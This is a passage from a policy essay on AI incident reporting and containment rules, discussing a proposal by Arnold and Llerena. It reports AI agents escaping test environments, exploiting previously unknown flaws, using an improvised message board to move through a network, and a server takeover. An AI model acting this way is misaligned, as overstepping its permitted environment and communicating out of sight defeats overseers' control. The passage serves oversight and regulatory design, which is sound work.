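Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected events even when nobody is harmed, and report regularly on models they haven't released. They accept that a wider duty needs lighter paperwork, perhaps a short notice first and a fuller account once the developer has dealt with the problem. The wider duty would have covered both the server takeover of 5 July and Anthropic's three incidents. It would also produce many reports of harmless events, and a small office could easily miss the important report among them.

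Reports alone wouldn't have contained the models. In Anthropic's case, the test machines could reach the internet, and a simple check for this before the tests would probably have been enough. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A law could require the check without anyone having to judge the model's disposition.

OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, so a check beforehand might well have found nothing. The best chance to intervene came on 27 June, when staff could already see agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. If a rule had required a test to stop when a model left its permitted environment, and not to restart until someone had assessed why it left, the staff on call would not have had to decide whether the signs were serious enough to stop the test.
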